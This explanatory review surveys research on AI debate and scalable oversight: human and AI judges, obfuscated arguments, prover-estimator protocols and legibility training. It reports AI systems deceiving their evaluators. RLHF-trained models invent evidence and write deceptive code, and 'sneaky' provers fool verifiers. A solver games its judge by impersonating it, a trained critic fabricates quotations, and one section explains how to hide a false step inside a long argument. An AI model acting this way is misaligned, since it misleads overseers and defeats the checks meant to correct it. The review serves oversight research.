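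Speaking order may have affected people's choices. People chose the first speaker 71% of the time, but the six AI models used for screening did so in only 9 of their 24 verdicts on the unaltered debates, so the first speaker's case wasn't obviously stronger. Showing the same debate to different people in both orders would settle the question.

### Training a model to win approval

Liu and colleagues told the AI debaters which tactics to use. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had already shown in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that ordinary training can make a model more misleading without such instructions. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly.

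In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model, one on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. Their 35 evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. There was too little human data on programming to train a second model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which imitated how people checked programs.

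| Training | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, from judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, from general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers became more convincing but hardly more correct. Evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers from the models before the first kind of training and 65% after it. The evaluators' overall error rate rose above 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

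The trained models defended wrong answers by selecting or inventing evidence, making consistent but untrue arguments, and using subtle causal fallacies. Their faulty programs were harder to read, passed the tests that evaluators wrote, and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. These results weaken the case that non-experts can rely on structure, because a consistent false argument contains no contradictions for them to notice.

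Wen and colleagues used small models from 2023, so their results do not measure current systems. The evaluators also had only three minutes, which is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Many invented quotations may have gone unnoticed only because nobody had time to look for them. There was also no opponent to point them out.

### Training a model to be easy to check

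Developers can also reward a model for solutions that are easy to check, a property called legibility. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with primary-school mathematics problems. They first found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions hard for people to check in limited time. Even a correct solution can be hard to check because of how it is written.

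Their alternative was a repeated contest between two models:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to write solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again on solutions from both roles, and the contest continues.

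The small verifier represented a human judge who is less capable than the system under supervision. As training progressed, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although nobody had trained the model on their reactions. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method, at least in this form, also needs problems with known answers, which an overseer of new research wouldn't have.

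People became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions. GPT-4 checked these solutions step by step and rated their steps as increasingly correct, so the remaining errors were probably getting subtler. The same training produced clear solutions both honest and sneaky, so a reader can't treat a clear, orderly solution as a sign of honest work.

The solutions that fooled the small verifier also tended to fool people, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues. Developers can therefore make legibility training cheaper by using a small model in place of human raters. But a system could also learn to mislead people by training against another AI model, without a human judge ever seeing the failed attempts.

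## What if every step looks sound and the conclusion is still false?

A long argument can have a false conclusion even though almost every step is sound. In the worst case, an honest opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step, and the judge can't tell the argument from a sound one. In theory, newer debate rules stop such arguments from winning, but they also reject some sound arguments, and nobody appears to have tested these rules with people.

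### Why one step was supposed to be enough

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a judge could settle a huge dispute by ruling on one small part of it. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks her how many there are in each half of the range. Her answers must add up to 170, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points out a wrong one. They repeat this with that half, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. If Alice says that 703 is prime, the judge only has to check that it equals 19 × 37.

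Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory it takes to solve them, to work out how far this could extend a judge's reach. They modelled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows like a fixed power of the question's length, such as n², and not exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. By checking a single adviser's solution, it can reach NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. In a two-move debate on a question q, Alice wins if

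∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

She has an opening x that the judge H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes. Longer debates add more alternating moves. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The judge can also ignore most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for anything a circuit of s logic gates can compute. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

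The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge rules correctly on what they finally present. Irving and colleagues doubted that people would always rule correctly, because of belief bias and because some steps contain words the judge doesn't know. For example, suppose both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still conclude that the free functor is unique. Irving and colleagues left open whether people are good at this kind of reasoning. People do only modestly well on abstract syllogisms, which suggests they may not be.

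*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a different doubt about the theory. An AI system may have an advantage over people mainly because it has learned facts they haven't, rather than because it can compute more.

### How the problem came up

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 on how evaluators could get correct answers from experts in fields the evaluators didn't know. The team then ran debates between people about physics questions with counterintuitive answers. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that the first judges, recruited online, often judged badly. After that, the team accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical-reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong.

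Each debater broke an answer into claims, and the debate then moved to one of them. Dishonest debaters found several ways to exploit the rules, which Barnes and Christiano changed to stop them. One trick was to make claims that were each true but misleading together. The honest debater had to attack a single claim, and none was false. Under the new rules, the honest debater could instead dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Ought's critics could not make this objection because they could only quote from the film review.

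Barnes and Christiano found no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which a few steps are wrong but neither debater knows which.

### How to hide a false step

Suppose that a drug is dangerous and Alice wants to argue that it is safe. She picks a related statement that could easily be true or false, and makes two claims:

1. The drug does not reach the brain.
2. If the drug does not reach the brain, it is safe.

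Bob has seen the drug harm patients, so he knows that one of these claims is false. The first is false if the drug reaches the brain, and the second is false if it doesn't. But Bob doesn't know whether the drug reaches the brain, and Alice doesn't need to know.

Alice can keep splitting her claims. Barnes and Christiano show how in formal logic, where "⇒" means "implies". To defend any claim P, she picks another uncertain statement B and claims both B ⇒ P and (B ⇒ P) ⇒ P. If P is true, both new claims are true, but if P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. So if Alice starts with a false claim, each round of splitting doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false. After ten rounds, 1,023 of her 1,024 claims are true.

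Bob can have conclusive evidence that Alice is wrong and still not know which of her claims is false. A quick test can prove that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without revealing its factors. If Alice claims that such a number has no factor below some value X and none above it, Bob knows that at least one of the two claims is false. But if he could always tell which half of a range contained a factor, he could keep narrowing the range until he found one, and RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding such factors. In the debate about primes up to 1,000, Bob could find the false claim by counting the primes in each half.

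### What checking a few steps tells a judge

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is bad. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find the bad one with probability

20 / 1,000 = 0.02

If only one of an argument's 1,000 steps is bad, a judge who checks 20 at random will miss it 98% of the time, and would have to check 500 to have an even chance of finding it. Random checking works much better if the conclusion is false only when many steps are bad. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were bad, a sample of 20 would include at least one about 88% of the time.

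High confidence in each step doesn't solve the problem. If the judge is 99.9% sure of each step and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the judge would have to be about 99.99% sure of each step. People can rarely justify that much confidence in a judgement about evidence.

If each step is 99.9% likely to be true but the steps are not independent, the chance that the whole argument holds could be almost anything. If all the steps depend on the same assumption and fail together, that chance is 99.9%. If exactly one step is bad and it is equally likely to be any of them, the argument certainly fails, even though each step is still 99.9% likely to be true. Bob is in the second situation when he faces an obfuscated argument. If the judge asks him about any particular step, he has to admit that it is probably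 fine.

### A sound argument under a weak attack

Now suppose Alice has a sound argument with 1,000 steps and Bob is dishonest. Bob says there must be a mistake somewhere but that he can't find it. The judge checks a few steps and finds nothing wrong. This is almost exactly what the judge sees when Alice's argument is obfuscated and Bob is honest.

If the judge rules for Alice whenever Bob can't find the mistake, obfuscated arguments will win. If the judge rules for Bob, he can defeat any long argument by claiming that it contains a hidden mistake.

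A judge can't identify an obfuscated argument by its length or complexity, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano give two honest arguments about physics, each with about 30 parts even though less than half of the argument was written out. In the parts that a judge would have to rule on, the debaters' largest disagreement was 100% against 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

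An expert may have good reason to distrust an obfuscated argument but be unable to explain that reason to the judge. One reply in the discussion below *Debate update* gives the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that a particular approach will get messy. That feeling may be reliable, but the judge cannot check it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough to be searched for flaws, or when its conclusion would hold despite a few of them. Ought's claim trees had only about four steps each, so people could check them all.

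### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to have the opponent search the argument for a bad step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the debater to write out every step in a form that a person could check. The opponent reads all the steps, predicts which one a person would reject, and shows the judge only that one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. For example, a person supervising an AI system that drafts contracts would read a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract.

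The drawback is the amount of writing. An AI system can easily write a 1,000-step argument, but if every claim rests on ten others and the argument is ten levels deep, the bottom level has ten billion claims. The original form of debate was attractive because the debaters only had to write out the part they disagreed about.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps that advantage by changing the opponent's task. Bob, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice, the prover, then has to find a mistake in his estimates.

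1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
5. She breaks this subclaim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates those. If his new estimates imply a different probability for the subclaim, Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction and loses it if she didn't.
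6. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's estimate.

For example, suppose Bob gave a subclaim a probability of 0.6 and Alice said this was too low. If his new estimates imply 0.8, she gains 0.2. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. She also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when Bob gives her answer a higher probability.

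Suppose Alice offers an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a probability of 0.9. His estimates are consistent, and they imply that the argument fails. Alice can pick a subclaim and say that 0.9 is too low. If a person judged it straight away, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the rest of the time:

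0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

So she gains nothing on average unless she knows more than Bob about where the false subclaim is.

### The stability condition

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still say that one of them is false and give each a probability of 0.9. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but his error on each subclaim is only 0.1. To counter this, the protocol multiplies the stakes by a number, ρ, in every round, so that Bob can lose more from a small error late in the debate than he gained from a large one earlier. This works only if his errors don't shrink faster than the stakes grow.

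The stability condition limits how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of changing. This must hold no matter how the errors depend on one another. The table shows the smallest ρ for three arguments.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Greatest chance that the conclusion changes if each part is 0.1% likely to be wrong |
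|---|---|---|---|
| All of 1,000 steps must hold | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Most of 99 papers support a claim, and 50 do | 1 | 50 | 5% |
| Most of 900 studies support a claim, and 600 do | 150 | 4 | 0.4% |

In the last row, 150 of the 600 supporting studies would have to be wrong, which is one in four, so ρ is 4. Arguments from many pieces of evidence, such as those in empirical science and law, can therefore be quite stable. A mathematical proof usually isn't, because one bad step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. The engineer's argument for the aluminium bracket is also fragile, since it fails if either the endurance limit or the step from dry air to sea spray is wrong.

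If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, she may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer kind of mistake. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) agree in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, but point out that the protocol would not be very useful if this happened with many important questions.

### What the proof establishes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that in a debate with d rounds, Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does, if she has a stable argument and knows the right answer to every subclaim. They also proved that if she answers only a fraction c of questions correctly, a suitable Bob can keep her average reward to at most c/ρ^(d+1), plus an error that he can shrink by computing more. This is true even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, as long as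 she has stable arguments for her answers.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. The July 2026 version corrects it.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would produce one. It relies on a procedure that nobody could run, because the procedure needs the right answers to the questions. The bound on how much Bob has to compute contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but more than a billion for ten. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice could still win with a false answer to some of them.

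Li and colleagues removed that last limitation in 2026 with a simpler protocol. Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there, so he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If Alice's answer is wrong, each run of d rounds catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, that probability is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would catch her 95% of the time. If every step had to hold and each claim had ten subclaims, the probability would be 1 in 1,000, the same as checking one of 1,000 steps at random.

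They also proved that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from requested verdicts. Cleverer protocols of this kind therefore won't make fragile arguments easy to check.

In both protocols, the human judge rules on only one small claim, at the end. But Li and colleagues assume that a person can easily verify that the answers to the subclaims would settle the original claim. This is a judgement about structure, and Ought's judges got it wrong in the argument about the film banned in China. If people make that mistake here, Alice can win with a false claim whose subclaims are all true.

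### How often does this happen in practice?

Neither team tested its protocol with people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed experiments as future work in July 2026, and no study published since then appears to have tried either protocol with human judges.

There is also little evidence on how common obfuscated arguments are. Michael and colleagues did not find them a significant problem in their debates about science fiction stories. In debates between humans, they blamed a confusing debate for only 4% of the wrong verdicts, or about one case. But their debaters could often settle a point by quoting the story, while the physics debaters had to build an answer from many steps of reasoning. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be strong dishonest strategies their debaters never discovered. They hope that judges who can't follow an argument will at least report that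 they are unsure, but their judges were often overconfident.

Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. This is worrying because they hadn't set out to look for such arguments. But they ran only a few debates and hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. They were also less sure that the tactic helps a dishonest debater in ordinary debates without a fixed structure, where it is easier to be vague or change the subject.

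People may also be worse at this tactic than AI systems, which can write hundreds of plausible subclaims in minutes. A system rewarded in training for winning could learn the tactic without anyone teaching it.

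## What do AI judges without the relevant knowledge show?

AI judges can often pick the honest side of a debate on a subject they know nothing about. But being able to check a few facts can make them less accurate, and they often accept a critic's objections without properly testing them. AI judges are cheap and easy to control, but their judgments don't reliably predict how people would judge the same arguments.

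### Why use an AI model as the judge?

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as "stand-ins for human judges" of stronger ones. Their experiments took about five million calls to AI models, too many to replace with human judgements.

AI judges also give researchers more control than human judges do. A person can't forget a debate they have read, but researchers can show the same debate to a fresh copy of a model as often as they like and change one thing each time, such as whether the judge can look up a fact. If the debate is about an invented topic, the researchers know exactly which facts the judge has.

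This control doesn't make the model a good substitute for a person. The debates that Carro and colleagues tested helped people but often did nothing for weaker AI judges. An AI judge's instructions can also greatly affect its accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), Rahman and colleagues report that AI judges told to act as particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time. AI judges without such personas scored 69.8%, almost the same as the human judges' 70.1%, but similar scores don't mean that they made the same mistakes or had the same reasons.

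The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues covered nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate on these questions than answering unaided, though judges did best when they could read the article themselves. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a less capable model. On these, judges were little or no more accurate after a debate than without one. This suggests that much of the benefit in the first three sets came from information in the debaters' quotations and not from their reasoning.

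Debate consistently beat a single adviser. When the adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges believed it about as readily when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers had trained all these models to be honest, which may have made the side defending the wrong answer argue badly.

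### Debates about invented worlds

A 2026 experiment came closer to testing structure alone by using an invented subject. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their governments, history and unresolved problems. The researcher then produced 106 questions that required combining several facts about a continent. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

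One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The correct answer was that it had strengthened the Compact. The blockade forced the Compact to learn to smelt iron, and within six years it was producing more iron than it had ever produced bronze. The Confederacy lost 60% of its toll income. The wrong answer was that the blockade had weakened the Compact by cutting off its tin and forcing it to develop an inferior metal at great cost.

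Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. Each side made three statements. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the description of the world. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

In some conditions, the judge could also check facts with an "oracle", another copy of the larger model that had the description. The judge asked whether the text supported a statement, and the oracle was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest side won.

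| Checks allowed | Before the larger judge | Before the smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates) | 0.0% | not tested |

With no checks, the larger judge chose the wrong side in only 6 of 318 debates. With one check it did so in 28, an increase too large to be explained by chance. The smaller judge's errors rose from 59 to 68 with one check, which could easily be due to chance, and to 83 with two checks, which is less likely to be. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from too few debates to show that 20 checks are better than none.

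### How a true fact can mislead

The researcher read the debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes.

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began when it checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and the oracle's answer made the statement look false. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid, but not whether anyone disputed it. The oracle answered "no" instead of "not addressed", and the judge lost confidence in the honest side. A better oracle would prevent some of these mistakes.

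The other cause matters more for judging structure, and it accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. When the oracle confirmed it, the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument.

Suppose the judge in the blockade debate asks whether the Compact lost its supply of tin, and the oracle says yes. By Bayes' rule, this should not change the judge's mind, because the fact is equally likely whichever answer is right. Losing the tin seems to support the dishonest side, but it also pushed the Compact into making iron. The judge would learn more by asking about a point the two sides dispute, such as whether the Confederacy's toll income soon recovered.

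The judge in this example correctly confirmed a claim but missed that it was irrelevant to the conclusion, and irrelevant reasons are one of the main structural flaws. The judge might have done better without the check, because it would then have had to compare the two arguments as a whole. A judge who can confirm only one or two statements will tend to give them too much weight. The debaters also could not respond to the oracle's answers, so the honest side could not object that the confirmed fact was irrelevant.

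People might make the same mistake. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers also became more confident after searches that could not have settled the question. But nobody has run the invented-worlds experiment with human judges.

### Was the judge following the reasoning?

The larger judge succeeded 98% of the time without checks, but it could have found the honest side in several ways other than relying on structure. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a judge can rely on structure when it can't check substance.

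Because the world was invented, the judge had no knowledge of its particular facts, but it still had general knowledge. In a published extract from the blockade debate, the dishonest debater claims that iron is an inferior substitute for bronze. A judge that has learned about the Iron Age has good reason to doubt this, even though the Ossene Compact never existed.

The honest debater also sounds better informed. In the same extract, it gives a figure for the lost tolls (60%) and the year iron overtook bronze, while the dishonest debater mostly says what "likely" happened to quality and costs. The dishonest debater also concedes that iron output grew and that the Confederacy lost income, then tries to explain both away. A judge could pick the right side by trusting whoever gave more precise facts, or whoever's facts the other side accepted. The second is a reasonable way to judge a debate,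 but both would fail against a debater willing to invent figures and deny everything.

The published results also include no test in which the judge saw only a question and its two possible answers. If the correct answers looked more natural or more detailed, the judge could have guessed many of them without reading the debate. To test more directly whether a judge can find structural flaws, researchers would have to give both sides equally specific facts, plant a structural flaw in one argument, and ask the judge to find it.

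This was one person's small experiment with models from 2024, chosen partly because they were cheap to run. More capable debaters might argue for false answers much better, and more capable judges might be less influenced by irrelevant facts. The questions also came from only three worlds, so the 318 debates were far from independent.

### Does the judge check what the critic says?

A non-expert may have all the relevant information and still lack the skill to use it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied AI judges in this position. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a weaker model saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was correct. In the debate condition, a copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. In the comparison condition,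 the solver defended its own answer without a critic.

The score was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 61% of the solutions were correct, a judge that accepted them all would have an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38. The table gives the change in score in hundredths. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

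| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change with a critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

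The critic helped in the first three pairs, mostly by getting judges to reject wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to test. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the objection as if it were testimony. Because these two conditions were either both present or both absent, the results can't show whether one would be enough without the other. The first gain in the table also fell to 7.3 when the judge received simpler instructions.

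In one example from the first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same research, a program had to build a tree of n connected points so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a given total, s. The solution rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge ran the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the solution. When a critic pointed out the real minimum and gave a case that would fail, the judge worked through n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the solution.

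In the other example, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong result when n was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for that case, but no such rule existed. After what looked like careful checking, the judge dismissed the decisive objection with high confidence.

A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. In the three pairs where the critic helped, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

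Further results made the judges look less independent. In the June 2026 version of the post, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge in the stronger Qwen pair had a recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check for itself. Yet the same judge had appeared to do its own checking in 98% of the reviewed cases. Some of the drop is expected because a problem that fools the critic is probably harder for the judge too. The critic and judge also came from the same family of models, so they may have had the same blind spots.

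The later version adds mathematics problems, on which the gpt-oss pair did benefit from a critic. So a pair that fails on one kind of task may still succeed on another.

In all of these tests, the critic was free to agree with the solution and had no reason to invent a flaw. A judge will usually do well by following such a critic, but may do badly by following one that is rewarded for winning.

### What happens when the critic is trained to win?

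Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was weaker than the model being trained and did not change during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

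In the simpler version, a solver called Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. Alice's reward kept rising, but the solver's accuracy peaked early and then fell. Alice had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began to repeat Alice's steps and accept unjustified claims.

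In the debate version, a critic called Bob argued against each solution before the judge ruled. The same model played both roles. If three-quarters of the judge's repeated verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The table shows the highest accuracy Alice reached on problems held back from training.

| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
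| Judge who has also read Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Bob's critiques therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the right answers. The gain is only two percentage points, but Alice's accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. In a field where nobody has the right answers, developers wouldn't know when to stop training, so this stability may matter more than the gain.

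Bob learned to exploit the judge too. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice really had skipped, but others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. By the end of training, he rarely confirmed correct solutions, even when instructed to. According to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, he used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's work contained a catastrophic flaw. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit his critiques to 150 words, which may also have stopped him from explaining subtle errors.

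Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words. Bob now invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from replies, but their critics weren't trained to win and had little incentive to make false objections. A reply is probably more useful when the objection may be false.

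The researchers also found it hard to teach Bob to convince the judge of the correct verdict. He improved only slowly when they rewarded him for doing so, though he learned to classify solutions well when they rewarded him for that instead. So an honest critic can recognize the correct verdict and still fail to convince the judge of it, as some honest debaters did in the human debates about science fiction stories.

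Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about Bob's dishonesty in itself, because developers would discard him after training and keep only Alice's solutions. They compare him to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible for one side. Other results support the idea that a solver can improve even if its judge is often wrong. In a similar training experiment with easier problems, critics learned to make harsh, baseless attacks and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver still became more accurate.

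Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training with less compute by generating many solutions to each problem and selecting the ones that a weak AI judge rated highest. On programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's ratings but made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but also selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference. The main test had only 28 questions in three fields, so it could have missed a small benefit.

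Kenton and colleagues warn that people may make different mistakes than their AI judge, which resembled the model it was judging. A person would probably notice a solution written as if it came from the judge. But irrelevant mathematics can impress people, and a critic trained against human judges could learn to use irrelevant mathematics instead.

These mathematics experiments also couldn't show whether a judge recognised flawed reasoning, because the judge had to rule on the final answer. Even if Bob found a real gap, the judge still had to work out whether Alice's answer was right, which is harder than seeing the gap. Elasky and colleagues had the same problem in their own mathematics trials, where models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps.

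## How should an oversight protocol use non-expert judges?

Non-expert judges are more useful for raising doubts about an argument than for giving the final verdict on it. Training, checklists and larger panels may each improve their judgement, but a system that has learned which mistakes people share can get around all three. A more promising protocol would have experts or software check the claims while non-experts flag the inferences that need a closer look.

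### Training the judges

A short lesson can help people recognise fallacies. In *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news* (2023), Hruschka and Appel gave 116 people a 30-minute written lesson on either fallacies or fake news. A week later, those who had studied fallacies were better at identifying fallacious arguments, but the two groups were equally good at telling real news from fake. The two lessons may have helped equally with the news task, or neither may have helped, so it isn't clear that the skill of spotting fallacies carries over to other tasks.

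Longer courses have larger effects. Based on the figures in Abrami and colleagues' review, a separate course in critical thinking would move an average student to about the 65th percentile, and combining general principles with subject teaching would move the student to about the 83rd. This is a problem for oversight because the approach that works best also teaches the judges the subject. Short courses for the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers, who already knew their subject, had only a slight effect.

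Training should also teach people not to flag sound steps. At the error rates of von der Mühlen's first-year students, only about one flag in seven would be correct in a 20-step argument with one flaw. If training taught them to spot every flawed step but didn't reduce their false alarms, about one flag in five would be correct. If it instead halved their false alarms without helping them spot more flaws, about one in four would be correct. A course that shows people only fallacies could make false alarms more common, so both the lessons and the tests need to include sound arguments.

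### Checklists and reasons

A checklist makes judges consider particular questions before they give a verdict. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal for a debate experiment, has judges rate the truth of each subclaim on a slider and state their confidence before they choose a winner. An AI model trained on data from psychology experiments would also evaluate the subclaims for signs of deception. But a truth slider asks non-experts about substance, which is what they are least able to judge. Questions about structure would suit them better:

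1. If all these reasons were true, would they be enough to support the conclusion?
2. Would the conclusion be any less likely without this reason?
3. What else could explain the evidence, and what would you expect to see that isn't here?

Some indirect evidence supports such questions. Shaw's participants did better when they rated believability and strength separately, and Selden and Selden's students improved as they reread the proofs and answered questions. But Ought's judges were instructed to assume the subclaims were true, which is much like the first question, and they still overlooked missing evidence. The third question might have helped them with the banned film. A poor list of questions may not help at all. GPT-4's suggested questions did not make Recchia and colleagues' freelancers more accurate.

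A stricter rule would let judges reject an argument only if they name the step that fails and say why. Someone else could then check the objection, and the arguer could answer it. This would discourage judges from rejecting everything and expose a judge who was right for the wrong reason. An overseer could also mix in arguments with known flaws and see whether judges find them. The planted flaws might also help judges stay alert, which UK AISI worries will be hard for people who audit a stream of nearly faultless AI work.

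Writing down their reasons doesn't by itself protect judges from manipulation. Liu and colleagues classified the explanations judges gave in the debates about detective stories and found that no particular basis for a verdict protected judges from the manipulations. Judges' accuracy was also unrelated to whether they expressed uncertainty or mentioned flaws in how the arguments were made.

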